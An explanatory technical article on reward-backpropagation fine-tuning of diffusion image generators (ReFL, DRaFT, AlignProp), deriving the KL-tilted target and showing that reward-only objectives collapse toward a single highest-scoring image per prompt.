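# What direct reward backpropagation through diffusion sampling converges to without a KL penalty

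## Diffusion sampling, reward models and the reward-tilted target

Reward backpropagation fine-tunes an image generator using a reward model, a second neural network that scores each generated picture. Since both networks are differentiable, a training program can work backwards through the steps that produced the picture, compute how the score would change with each of the generator's weights, and adjust the weights to raise the score. The best-known versions, ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, date from 2023 and are fast. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, report that DRaFT raised a common aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than an earlier method based on reinforcement learning. They also report that their generators improved at first and then collapsed into making very similar high-scoring images.

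Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the more familiar method, usually raises the reward while penalizing the generator for moving away from the original model. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes this standard approach, in which the penalty is most often a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The reward term in ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp contains no such penalty. With a KL penalty, the exact optimum is the reward-tilted distribution, which makes it a natural reference for judging what reward backpropagation produces.

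### From noise to image

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise. To train one, engineers take a captioned image x_0, blend it with Gaussian noise ε,

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

and adjust the network until it predicts ε well from the blend x_t, the noise level t and the caption c. The number α_t falls from 1 at t = 0, the clean image, to nearly 0 at t = T, where hardly anything of the picture survives.

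Generation runs the other way. It starts from x_T, a draw of pure noise, and works down to x_0. At each step the network produces its noise estimate ε_θ, and subtracting that estimate gives a guess at the finished picture, the one-step prediction:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ) / √α_t

Early on this guess is a blur, so the sampler does not stop there. It puts most of the noise back, slightly less than before, and tries again from the cleaner state. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write the step as

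x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − α_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε_θ + σ_t · ε

The first term is the current guess. The second adds back some of the noise the network just estimated, and the third adds fresh random noise in an amount set by σ_t. One nonzero setting of σ_t gives the older sampler, DDPM (also called ancestral sampling), which adds fresh noise at every step, while setting σ_t to zero throughout gives DDIM, which adds none. Both use the same trained network, so switching between them requires no retraining.

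Two DDPM runs from the same x_T end in different images, whereas under DDIM the image is a fixed function of x_T and the prompt. All variety among DDIM images for one prompt therefore comes from the starting noise. Fine-tuning changes this function but not the distribution of x_T. DDIM also needs far fewer steps. Song and colleagues generated good samples 10 to 50 times faster than with DDPM, which originally took 1,000 steps per image. Clark and colleagues used DDIM with 50 steps for DRaFT and found that ancestral sampling performed about as well.

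For each prompt, the pre-trained generator, or base model, produces images from a distribution p_base. Sampling from p_base is easy, since it only takes another run with new noise, but computing the probability of a given image is much harder. Stable Diffusion, the family of models used in the founding experiments, denoises in a compressed latent space and then uses a decoder to turn the result into pixels, so the reward gradient must pass through the decoder as well.

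Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It blends image and noise along a straight line, (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, and the network learns the velocity along that line, ε − x_0, averaged over all the lines that pass through a given point. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes this version and its sampling rule, which follows the velocity from noise to image by solving an ordinary differential equation. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) explains that this is equivalent to DDIM under certain conditions, so one can rewrite either sampler as the other. A survey, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), treats the question of whether diffusion or flow matching is better in principle as more or less settled, and the practical work as getting good images in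 few steps. The two look alike for reward backpropagation, because both turn noise into an image through differentiable steps.

### What the reward models measure

The LAION aesthetic predictor is the simplest of the common reward models. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes how LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, made it. The image first goes through CLIP, a network that turns images and text into comparable vectors called embeddings. A linear model then uses the image embedding to predict how much people would say they like the image, from 1 to 10. The ratings came from about 176,000 AI-generated images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs from a photography contest site. The prompt is not an input, so a landscape gets the same score whether the user asked for a landscape or a bicycle. Because the model is linear, the direction in embedding space that increases the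 score fastest is the same for every image.

That direction favours cityscapes and portraits over abstract paintings. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) ran the predictor on 81,444 WikiArt artworks. The median score was 5.97 for cityscapes, 5.90 for portraits and 4.94 for abstract paintings, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Picasso's median was 5.51, compared with 7.09 for Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes.

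Three other models take the prompt as well as the picture, and all three come from human comparisons between images for the same prompt:

- ImageReward, from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, uses BLIP, another image-and-text network, and 136,892 compared pairs covering 8,878 prompts. The same paper introduced ReFL.
- PickScore, from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 583,747 choices by users of a public web app. Its score is the inner product of the prompt's embedding and the image's, times a constant.
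- HPSv2, from Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, is also a fine-tuned CLIP. Its data are 798,090 choices by hired annotators.

ImageReward and PickScore are trained on human comparisons between images. If people preferred image x to image y, the loss is −log σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. The loss shrinks as r(x) increases relative to r(y). Because the loss depends only on this difference, adding 5 to every score for a given prompt would not change it, so the scores have no natural zero.

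These reward models are also noisy. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, ImageReward 61.1% and the LAION predictor 56.8%, the same as random guessing. Chance is above 50% because of how the metric credits ties. Human annotators got 68.0%, but they were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the original user had in mind, while PickScore had the advantage of training on data from the same app. People also disagree with each other. Wu and colleagues found 65.2% agreement between annotators when the two pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, and over 90% when one came from GLIDE, a visibly weaker model.

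A score of this kind is most reliable for images like those the annotators saw. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem with earlier scorers in general, which learned mostly from the Stable Diffusion images of their day. Its own scorer, the successor to HPSv2, has a larger vision-language model as its backbone and learns from 1.17 million comparisons, including some with high-quality real photographs. This widens the range of images on which the score is meaningful, but the range is still limited, and maximizing the score does not in itself keep a generator's images within it.

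### LoRA

Many fine-tuning runs leave the generator's original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* for language models, freezes each weight matrix W_0 and adds a trainable product BA of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W_0 + BA. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. Training far fewer numbers saves memory, which is the main reason Clark and colleagues used it. Because BA holds everything the model learned from the reward, one can also multiply it by a factor s when generating images, with s = 0 giving the base model and s = 1 the fully fine-tuned one.

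### The tilted distribution

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous x. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. When p is the fine-tuned generator's distribution and q is p_base, the average runs over the pictures that the fine-tuned generator makes, so pictures that the base model would almost never produce are expensive. Dropping pictures is cheaper. A generator that gives up half of what the base model makes, and keeps the other half in the same proportions, pays log 2, or about 0.69. But it can't concentrate forever for free: if p_base spreads its probability smoothly over a continuous space, a point mass (all the probability on a single image) has infinite divergence from it.

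Now put the reward and the penalty together. The task is to find the distribution p that maximises

J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − β · KL(p, p_base)

where E_p is the average over images drawn from p, and the temperature β > 0 sets the price of moving away from the base model. The answer is

p*(x) = p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

with Z, the sum of p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all images, there to make the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes a few lines, and Lu (2026) gives it in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, writing β for what is 1/β here. Take the logarithm of p*:

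log p*(x) = log p_base(x) + r(x)/β − log Z

Substitute that into the definition of KL(p, p*):

KL(p, p*) = KL(p, p_base) − E_p[r(x)]/β + log Z

Then multiply by β and rearrange:

J(p) = β · log Z − β · KL(p, p*)

The first term on the right does not depend on p. The second is never positive, and is zero only when p = p*. So p* is the unique maximiser, and any other distribution falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from p*. The proof lets p range over every possible distribution, but gradient training of a network does not, so training on a loss with a KL term may still not reach p*.

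*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* calls this tilt, with β = 1, a standard way to formalise alignment for image generators. The most useful way to read it is as a rule about odds. For any two images x and y,

p*(x)/p*(y) = p_base(x)/p_base(y) · exp( (r(x) − r(y))/β )

Two images with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the base model, so the tilt preserves variety among equally good images. An image that the base model never makes still has zero probability, however high its reward. Preference scores have no fixed zero point, but this doesn't affect the target, because a constant added to all rewards for a prompt cancels. Doubling every reward, however, has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the reward model it goes with.

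In a simple example, the base model can make only three images for a given prompt. Image A is ordinary and common, B is better and less common, and C is rare and scores slightly higher than B.

| Image | Base probability | Reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 5.0 | 0.453 | 0.012 |
| B | 0.25 | 6.0 | 0.440 | 0.640 |
| C | 0.05 | 6.2 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

The average reward is 5.31 under the base model, 5.57 at β = 1 and 6.06 at β = 0.2. At β = 0.2, A has almost no probability, and B is the most likely image even though C has the highest reward. C's reward is 0.2 higher than B's, which multiplies its odds against B by e, or about 2.7, but C is five times less likely than B under the base model. C becomes more likely than B only when β drops below about 0.124.

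At β = 0.2, always producing C gives a lower J than the tilted distribution p*, even though no image has a higher reward. Its reward is 6.2 and its divergence from the base model is log 20 ≈ 3.00, so J = 6.2 − 0.2 × 3.00 = 5.60, compared with 5.81 for p*. The gap of 0.21 equals 0.2 times the divergence of "always C" from p*, in agreement with the identity.

It is also possible to sample from p* without training anything. According to Lu, the simplest algorithm that is exact in the limit of many samples is to draw many images from the base model, give each one the weight exp(r(x)/β), and resample in proportion to the weights. In the example, 1,000 draws would contain about 50 copies of C, each with roughly 400 times the weight of a copy of A. When good images are rare, nearly all the weight falls on a few draws and most of the computation is wasted, which is a major reason to change the generator's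 parameters instead.

Clark and colleagues define the DRaFT objective as the average reward over prompts and starting noises. This is the first half of J, without the KL term. The objective does not include p_base, so the base model enters only as the starting point for training.

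## How ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp compute their gradients

Clark and colleagues write the DRaFT objective as

J(θ) = E[ r( sample(θ, c, x_T), c ) ]

where θ stands for the trainable weights, c for a prompt from the training list and x_T for the starting noise. The function "sample" runs the whole denoising loop and returns the finished image x_0. Under DDIM nothing else is random, so for a given prompt and noise the score is an ordinary differentiable function of θ. A program can differentiate it like the loss of any other neural network, except that this network is 50 denoising steps deep, with a decoder and a reward model on top.

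One DRaFT training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and a fresh x_T for each.
2. Run 50 DDIM steps and decode the result into pixels.
3. Score each picture with the reward model.
4. Work backwards from the score through the reward model, the decoder and the denoising steps to get the gradient with respect to the LoRA weights.
5. Move those weights a little in the direction that raises the score.

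The reward model, the decoder and the text encoder stay as they were. In the smaller experiments, Clark and colleagues used batches of 4 and 2,000 updates, or 8,000 pictures in all, which took about an hour and a half on four of Google's TPUv4 chips. The larger runs used batches of 16 and 10,000 updates and took about eight hours on sixteen chips. (Anyone implementing the method from the printed algorithm should know that its last line has a minus sign, although the text describes gradient ascent, which needs a plus.)

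### The gradient as a sum over steps

Write one sampling step as x_{t−1} = f_t(x_t, θ), so that step T comes first and step 1 produces the finished image. The weights influence x_{t−1} directly, through the network call at step t, and also indirectly, because x_t came out of earlier calls to the same network. By the chain rule, the full gradient is a sum with one term per step, g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T, where

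g_t = ∇r(x_0) · ∂f_1/∂x_1 · … · ∂f_{t−1}/∂x_{t−1} · ∂f_t/∂θ

The term g_1 measures how the score would change if the weights changed only at the last step. The term g_50 does the same for the first step, but computing it requires multiplying the reward gradient by 49 Jacobians, the matrices ∂f/∂x that describe how each state depends on the one before. A product of that many matrices can grow or shrink exponentially, which is one reason to leave out the higher-numbered terms of the sum.

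Memory is the other reason. Differentiating a network call requires its activations, the intermediate values inside the network, and simple backpropagation stores the activations of all 50 calls until the backward pass reaches them. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which introduced AlignProp, estimates the memory needed for Stable Diffusion at about 1 TB by multiplying the 20 GB that ordinary training needs for one image by the number of steps. This is probably too high, since only the activations grow with the number of steps, while the weights and optimiser state are stored once. Still, no single graphics processor of the time had close to 1 TB of memory.

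LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters from 800 million to 800,000 and, according to the same paper, roughly halved memory use, to 512 GB. Gradient checkpointing reduced it further to 15 GB, which fits on one processor. With checkpointing, the program stores only the latent image x_t that enters each step and discards the activations. During the backward pass, it reruns the network on each stored x_t to recover that step's activations, then discards them after use. It therefore holds the activations of only one step at a time, plus 50 small latents. The gradient is the same as without checkpointing, but the second forward pass roughly doubles the computation per training step. Prabhudesai and colleagues also tried saving memory with EDICT, a modified sampler built from invertible layers. It ran at half the speed of checkpointing and reached an average reward of 2.95 after 100 epochs,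 compared with 3.30 for checkpointing.

### Where each method cuts the chain

Clark and colleagues describe DRaFT, its variants and ReFL as cases of one algorithm. The methods differ mainly in where they put a stop-gradient, an operation that returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero, so no gradient passes through it to earlier computations.

Full DRaFT has no stop-gradient and uses all 50 terms of the sum. DRaFT-K applies a stop-gradient to x_K, so it keeps only g_1 to g_K. The DRaFT paper favors small K because training was faster and ended at a higher reward. With K = 1, the program needs the activations of only one network call, so checkpointing is unnecessary. But every sampling step uses the same weights, so an update computed from the last step alone still changes the network's output at the other 49.

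DRaFT-LV ("low variance") is a refinement of DRaFT-1. Generating a picture takes 50 network calls, and DRaFT-1 gets just one gradient term out of them. DRaFT-LV reuses the finished picture. It adds a small amount of fresh noise to x_0, enough to bring it back to the noise level of the last step:

x_1 = √α_1 · x_0 + √(1 − α_1) · ε

with a stop-gradient on x_0. Then it denoises x_1 in a single call, scores the result and adds the gradient to the one it already has. It does this n times with different noise. Each copy gives another estimate of the last-step gradient for nearly the same picture, so some of the randomness cancels. With n = 2, Clark and colleagues found training about twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1, for about 10% more computation. They also tried to save the extra calls to the reward model by computing the reward's gradient once, at x_0, and reusing it for all the copies. That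 version was unstable and did not learn well, possibly because the reward's slope differs too much between x_0 and its re-noised copies.

ReFL, the earliest of these methods, runs the sampler without gradients to a random late step t, then makes one network call with gradients and scores the one-step prediction x̂_0 instead of a finished image. Xu and colleagues chose the range for t by tracking the ImageReward scores of one-step predictions over a 40-step run. Every prediction scored low for the first 15 steps, the better images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good generations from bad ones. ReFL therefore picks t from the last ten steps.

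*Reward Score Matching*, a 2026 paper that puts many reward fine-tuning methods into one framework, derives ReFL's gradient for score-based models and compares it with a related method that keeps the dependence on x_t. ReFL applies a stop-gradient to x_t in its one-step prediction, so the reward's gradient reaches the weights only through ε_θ. The signal at the network's output is the reward's gradient at x̂_0 multiplied by −√((1 − α_t)/α_t), with no Jacobians to multiply. This factor has size 1 when α_t = 0.5 and about 0.1 when α_t = 0.99, so the same reward gradient produces a larger signal at noisier steps.

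At the last sampling step, the predicted clean image is the final image, because α_0 = 1 and the DDIM formula adds no noise back. ReFL restricted to that step is therefore the same algorithm as DRaFT-1. Xu and colleagues report that keeping only the last step's gradient made training very unstable and gave bad results, which is their stated reason for choosing t at random. Clark and colleagues, however, found that DRaFT-1 slightly outperformed ReFL on HPSv2, with an average score of 0.347 against 0.343. The two groups used different reward models and learning rates, and only Clark's group is known to have trained LoRA weights. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, but neither paper establishes which does.

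AlignProp scores the finished image, as DRaFT does, but draws the number of differentiated steps K at random from 0 to 50 for each update. Prabhudesai and colleagues moved to this from full backpropagation, which collapsed within two epochs. They preferred it to a fixed K because a fixed cut-off always ignores the early steps, and they cite a 2017 paper by Tallec and Ollivier in which random truncation corrects this kind of bias. In AlignProp the correction is only partial. A uniform K includes the term g_t with probability of about 1 − t/50, so the average gradient is roughly

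Σ (1 − t/50) · g_t

Here g_1 counts almost in full, g_25 counts half and g_50 hardly at all. Recovering the full gradient on average would require dividing each term by its probability of inclusion, but Prabhudesai and colleagues' gradient has no such weights. AlignProp therefore follows a smoothly tapered version of the full gradient. This may well be an advantage, given the results of full backpropagation in the same experiments.

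| Method | Steps that carry gradient | Image scored |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | All 50 | Finished image |
| DRaFT-K | Last K | Finished image |
| DRaFT-LV | Last one, repeated on n re-noised copies | Finished image and the n denoised copies |
| ReFL, original | One, at random from the last 10 of 40 | One-step prediction |
| ReFL, as Clark and colleagues ran it | One, at random from the last 20 of 50 | One-step prediction |
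| AlignProp | Last K, with K random from 0 to 50 | Finished image |

Methods for the newer flow matching generators combine the same choices in new ways. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. DRTune (2024) differentiates several steps spread over the run but puts a stop-gradient on the network's input at each one, which removes the products of Jacobians. LeapAlign (2026) replaces the long backward path with two large jumps. The paper's own method, FlowBP, first runs the sampler without gradients and stores every state, then reruns a few chosen steps with gradients. Memory therefore depends on the number of chosen steps, and the signal passes through at most one Jacobian. The paper tests FlowBP on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-Klein-base. The objective is still the plain average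 reward.

### Policy gradients, which need only the score

DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization), the reinforcement learning method that both the DRaFT and the AlignProp papers use for comparison, never differentiates the reward. It treats each denoising step as a random action. With a sampler that adds fresh noise, step t has a probability density p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c), and the basic policy gradient is

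∇J = E[ r(x_0) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

Training makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. It uses only the reward's numerical value, so the reward can come from any source, including a human rater or a program that counts objects. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) gives text recognition and the object-detector checks in the GenEval benchmark as examples of rewards that reward backpropagation can't use directly. Sometimes such a reward can be made differentiable. Clark and colleagues rewrote the JPEG algorithm in a differentiable form so that they could reward pictures that compress well.

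DDPO uses only a single score for each picture, so it lacks the information in the reward's gradient, which gives a direction of improvement for every pixel. In Clark and colleagues' comparison on the aesthetic score, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which reached 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. They got that figure directly from DDPO's developers, because DDPO's published results had used a faulty implementation of the reward.

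Prabhudesai and colleagues measured a smaller gap, about 25-fold. On the same four processors, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. The base model already scored 2.74 on the training prompts, so these times cover only a small first gain. After 100 epochs the scores differed more, with AlignProp at 3.30 and DDPO at 2.87.

Clark and colleagues also tried the deterministic policy gradient, which trains a second network, a critic, to predict the final reward from an intermediate state and then differentiates the critic. This method outperformed full DRaFT but not the truncated versions, and the critic predicted the reward poorly at the noisy early steps.

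The choice of gradient is separate from whether to penalise distance from the base model. Fan and colleagues (2023) trained with policy gradients and a KL penalty, and Clark and colleagues used the same penalty in a side experiment with DRaFT.

### Which losses name a reference

Like DRaFT's main objective, AlignProp's loss has no term for the base model. It is

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ R(x_0)

summed over the N training prompts, with x_0 the picture for each.

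The original ReFL, by contrast, has two updates in its training loop. The first takes a captioned image from a pre-training set, adds noise to it and trains the network to predict that noise, as in ordinary diffusion training. The second is the reward update. Xu and colleagues used a batch of 64 for each, and their pre-training set was 625,000 LAION-5B images selected by aesthetic score. They say they added the pre-training loss and scaled down the reward loss to avoid rapid overfitting and stabilise training.

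ReFL's reward term has no reference, but the original procedure as a whole does, because it also includes a denoising loss. Up to a reweighting of noise levels, this loss is a bound on the average of −log p_θ(x) over the training images. Minimising that average is the same as minimising KL(q, p_θ), where q is the distribution those images come from. The reference is therefore q rather than p_base, as it would be with a KL penalty. A network that perfectly fitted the 625,000 attractive LAION pictures would no longer match the base model.

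The order of the distributions also differs, with the generator's distribution first in KL(p_θ, p_base) and second in KL(q, p_θ). Dropping pictures adds little to KL(p_θ, p_base) but increases KL(q, p_θ) the most. If the generator can no longer produce some kind of picture in the training set, the penalty grows without limit, while a new and strange picture increases it only by taking probability away from the others. This discourages collapse but does much less to stop the generator from adding pictures that exploit the reward model.

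One can see the difference in an idealised case. Suppose the loss were exactly KL(q, p) − λ · E_p[r] and p could be any distribution. For small enough λ, setting the derivative to zero gives

p(x) = q(x) / (μ − λ · r(x))

where the constant μ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Like the tilted distribution, this keeps every picture that q contains and favours the better ones, but the weight is a reciprocal instead of an exponential. Real ReFL training only approximates this, because it alternates two updates and measures the denoising loss as a squared error, so λ does not translate into a temperature β.

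The published formula for ReFL's reward term leaves unclear whether the reward has a ceiling, which matters for over-optimisation. Xu and colleagues write the term as λ · E[φ(r)], with λ = 0.001 and φ = ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Minimising this as written would push the scores down, so there must be a change of sign somewhere. If φ means max(0, a − r) for some constant a, pictures that score above a give no gradient, and the reward has a ceiling. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, instead includes λ · ReLU(r) in a quantity to maximise. In that version there is no ceiling, and pictures with negative scores give no gradient.

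Later work has treated the pre-training loss as optional:

- Clark and colleagues left it out of their common algorithm, so their comparison of ReFL with DRaFT is between two reward-only methods.
- Prabhudesai and colleagues referred to the official code for their ReFL baseline, but do not say whether they kept the loss.
- *Hyper-SD* (2024), on generating images in very few steps, gives the ReFL loss as the average of −r alone.
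- *Prompt Optimizer of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Abstract Concept Understanding* (2024) kept it when fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL, for the same reasons as the original.
- *FewStepRL* (2026) again has only the reward, times −λ.

*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov et al., 2025) describes ReFL as a reward-only method and adds a denoising loss on real images as an improvement. Its generator starts from a noised photograph instead of pure noise, and training it on the reward alone led to severe overfitting. *ImageReFL* scales the reward to between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by 10⁻³ and the denoising loss by 10⁻⁵, so the reward has 100 times the nominal weight of the denoising loss. In the original ReFL, the denoising loss had 1,000 times the nominal weight of the reward. The comparison is rough because the reward scales and update schedules also differ, but two papers that both regularise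 ReFL with a diffusion loss may be constraining the model to very different degrees.

At least one descendant of these methods, *DiffusionReward* (2025), adds a KL term to keep the generator near the base model it started from. It uses ReFL to restore damaged photographs of faces, and it also retrains the reward model as the generator changes, because reward hacking occurred in face restoration as well.

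Readers have to check the loss to know whether a particular ReFL result used a reference, because the name covers both cases.

### Weight decay as a pull toward the base model

Weight decay gives DRaFT one weak pull toward the base model. DRaFT trains with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.1, which shrinks every trainable weight slightly at each update. In ordinary training this pulls the network's weights toward zero, but with LoRA, shrinking A and B pulls the model toward the base model, because BA = 0 gives the base model.

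The pull is very weak. In the usual implementation of AdamW, each update multiplies a weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay, which in the smaller experiments is 1 − 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.99996. With no reward gradient, 2,000 such updates would shrink A and B by about 8% each and BA by about 15%. The decay has little effect against a steady reward gradient. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, and the decay cancels that movement only once the weight reaches about 10, while 2,000 updates of 0.0004 add up to 0.8. Clark and colleagues say that weight decay improved results slightly but was not critical.

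The decay also depends only on the weights, not on the images they produce. It treats two changes to BA of the same size alike, even though they can have very different effects on the generator's output. A KL penalty would penalize each change according to how far it moved the distribution of images.

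## What the reward-only objective is maximised by

If a generator could produce any distribution of images, with no limits from its architecture or training, the distribution with the highest average reward would put all its probability on the best-scoring image. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi et al., 2024) proves this as a lemma about reward fine-tuning.

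Fix a prompt c and let M be the highest score that any image gets for it. (Some image does reach M, because pixel values lie in a bounded range and a neural network's score varies continuously with them.) For any distribution p,

M − E_p[r(x, c)] = E_p[ M − r(x, c) ]

The reward r(x, c) never exceeds M, so the average reward can't either. The average equals M only if p gives no probability to images that score below M. If only one image x* scores M, p must be the point mass on x* to reach that average. If several images score M, every mixture of them reaches it.

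Jena and colleagues reach the same result with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities add up to 1, and the multiplier equals M. Both derivations depend on the average reward being linear in p. If a generator draws from one distribution half the time and from another the other half, its average reward is exactly halfway between theirs. A mixture therefore never has a higher average reward than the better of its components, and the least mixed distributions are point masses. A KL penalty makes the objective nonlinear in p, so a mixture can score higher than either component. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) also makes the objective nonlinear, by extending the expected reward to convex functionals of the whole generated distribution, including one based on image diversity. The lemma doesn't cover objectives like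 these.

The proof in Jena and colleagues also assumes that the reward is not flat at its maximum. This is reasonable for a preference score with many decimal places, but not for every reward. For example, if a detector gives 1 to any picture containing three apples and 0 to everything else, every distribution over three-apple pictures is optimal, from a single repeated picture to the full variety, and the lemma can't be used to choose between them. The same is true of ReFL if its ReLU caps the score.

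Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had already made the same point about language models. They stress that neither better exploration nor a better reward would help. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly, the optimum would be one output repeated. They concede that there is a case for wanting only the best output in translation or summarisation. The case is weaker for images, since someone who asks for four versions of a picture usually wants four different ones.

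Jena and colleagues call their lemma the "inevitability of reward hacking", which is a bit more than they prove. The lemma only concerns the variety of the images, while "reward hacking" usually suggests that the images are bad. With a perfect reward, the one surviving image would be the best possible. With a real reward model, its quality depends on how accurate the model is at its own maximum, which the lemma doesn't address.

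### One image for every starting noise

The DDIM sampler is a function x_0 = G(x_T, c) of the initial noise x_T and the prompt c. Fine-tuning does not change the distribution of x_T, so the output distribution for a given c can be a point mass only if G does not depend on x_T. At the optimum, G therefore maps every x_T to the same image x*.

A denoising network can represent such a function quite easily. It needs to output

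ε_θ = (x_t − √α_t · x*) / √(1 − α_t)

Substituting this into the one-step prediction gives x̂_0 = x* for any x_t. An ideal denoiser trained only on x* would learn the same prediction. In flow matching, the corresponding velocity is (x_t − x*)/t.

If a sampler follows an ordinary differential equation exactly and the velocity is smooth enough, two trajectories can never merge. Different noise samples then end in different images, so the generator can approach the point mass but not reach it. The velocity above avoids this restriction by growing without limit as t approaches 0. Real samplers take a few dozen discrete steps, which can merge trajectories.

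The lemma applies to each prompt separately. With PickScore or HPSv2, the best image for "a bicycle" can differ from the best image for "a landscape", so the optimal generator produces a single image for each prompt, but that image can vary between prompts. The LAION aesthetic score does not depend on the prompt, so a generator that fully maximised it would produce the same image whatever the prompt or noise.

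### Letting β fall to zero, and setting it to zero

The tilted distribution with β taken to zero is a nearly correct description of reward-only training. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why the tilt becomes a point mass as β falls. In the odds rule, the factor for any other image x against the best-scoring image x* is exp(−(r(x*) − r(x))/β), which goes to zero with β. The result assumes that x* is unique and that the base model can produce it.

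When images form a continuum, one has to compare regions instead of single images. Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026), in *MIRO*, state the limit in this form: for any margin δ, the probability of scoring within δ of the maximum tends to 1. It is easy to get a rate as well. Let m be the base model's probability of scoring within δ/2 of the maximum. Then the tilt's probability of scoring more than δ below the maximum is at most

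exp(−δ/(2β)) / m

This bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires β < δ / (2 · log(1/m)). If good images are rare, m is tiny, so β must be very small.

*Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao et al., 2024) distinguishes this limit from setting β to exactly zero. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-reward image among those with p_base(x) > 0. When β = 0, the base model drops out of the objective, so the optimum is the highest-reward input anywhere, which may not look like a natural image. DRaFT and AlignProp use the β = 0 objective.

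Reward models are reliable mainly on images like those in their training data. Uehara and colleagues point out that the usual statistical guarantees bound a reward model's average error over the training distribution. These guarantees don't cover inputs outside that distribution, so the input with the highest score overall is likely to be one the model scores wrongly.

Taken literally, the distinction makes little difference. Uehara and colleagues model the generator as a stochastic differential equation that adds noise at every moment, which under the usual regularity conditions gives every point in the space a positive density. The restriction p_base(x) > 0 then excludes nothing, and the two limits are the same point if the best image is unique. Unnatural images differ from natural ones in having extremely low density, but the limit doesn't depend on how low the density is, as long as it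 is positive.

A fixed β is sensitive to it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out when a rare, better-scoring output y becomes as likely as a common one x under the tilt:

β = ( r(y) − r(x) ) / ( log p_base(x) − log p_base(y) )

In one of their simulations, the rewards are 0.75 and 1.0 and the log-probabilities are about −4.05 and −5.95, so the formula predicts that the preferred output switches at β ≈ 0.132. It did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

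We can add an image D to the earlier example with images A, B and C, where C had reward 6.2 and base probability 0.05. D is a strange texture that the reward model scores at 9 and the base model generates with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. By the formula, C and D are equally likely at β ≈ 0.0123. C is about 10³⁸ times more likely than D at β = 0.02, but lowering β to 0.01 makes D about 10²³ times more likely than C.

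The answer therefore depends on the order of the limits. D's probability under the KL-penalised optimum goes to zero if its base probability shrinks to zero at fixed β, but goes to one if β shrinks to zero at a fixed positive base probability, however small. In practice the switch may happen at an even smaller β than in this example. A Stable Diffusion 1.5 latent has 16,384 numbers, so log-density gaps in the thousands are plausible. With a gap of 10,000 and a reward advantage of 3, D would become the more probable outcome only below β = 0.0003. A KL penalty with any ordinary β would therefore keep D's probability negligible, whereas the reward-only objective has no such threshold and D is its optimum.

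When several images tie for the highest reward, the limit as β → 0 and the case β = 0 differ even if p_base is positive everywhere. The tilt preserves the base model's odds between equally good images at every β > 0, so the limit preserves them too. For the three-apple detector, the limit is the base model restricted to three-apple pictures, with their full variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the filtered model and treats it as the ideal outcome for pass-or-fail rewards. At β = 0 the filtered model is still optimal, but so is a model that always generates the same three-apple picture.

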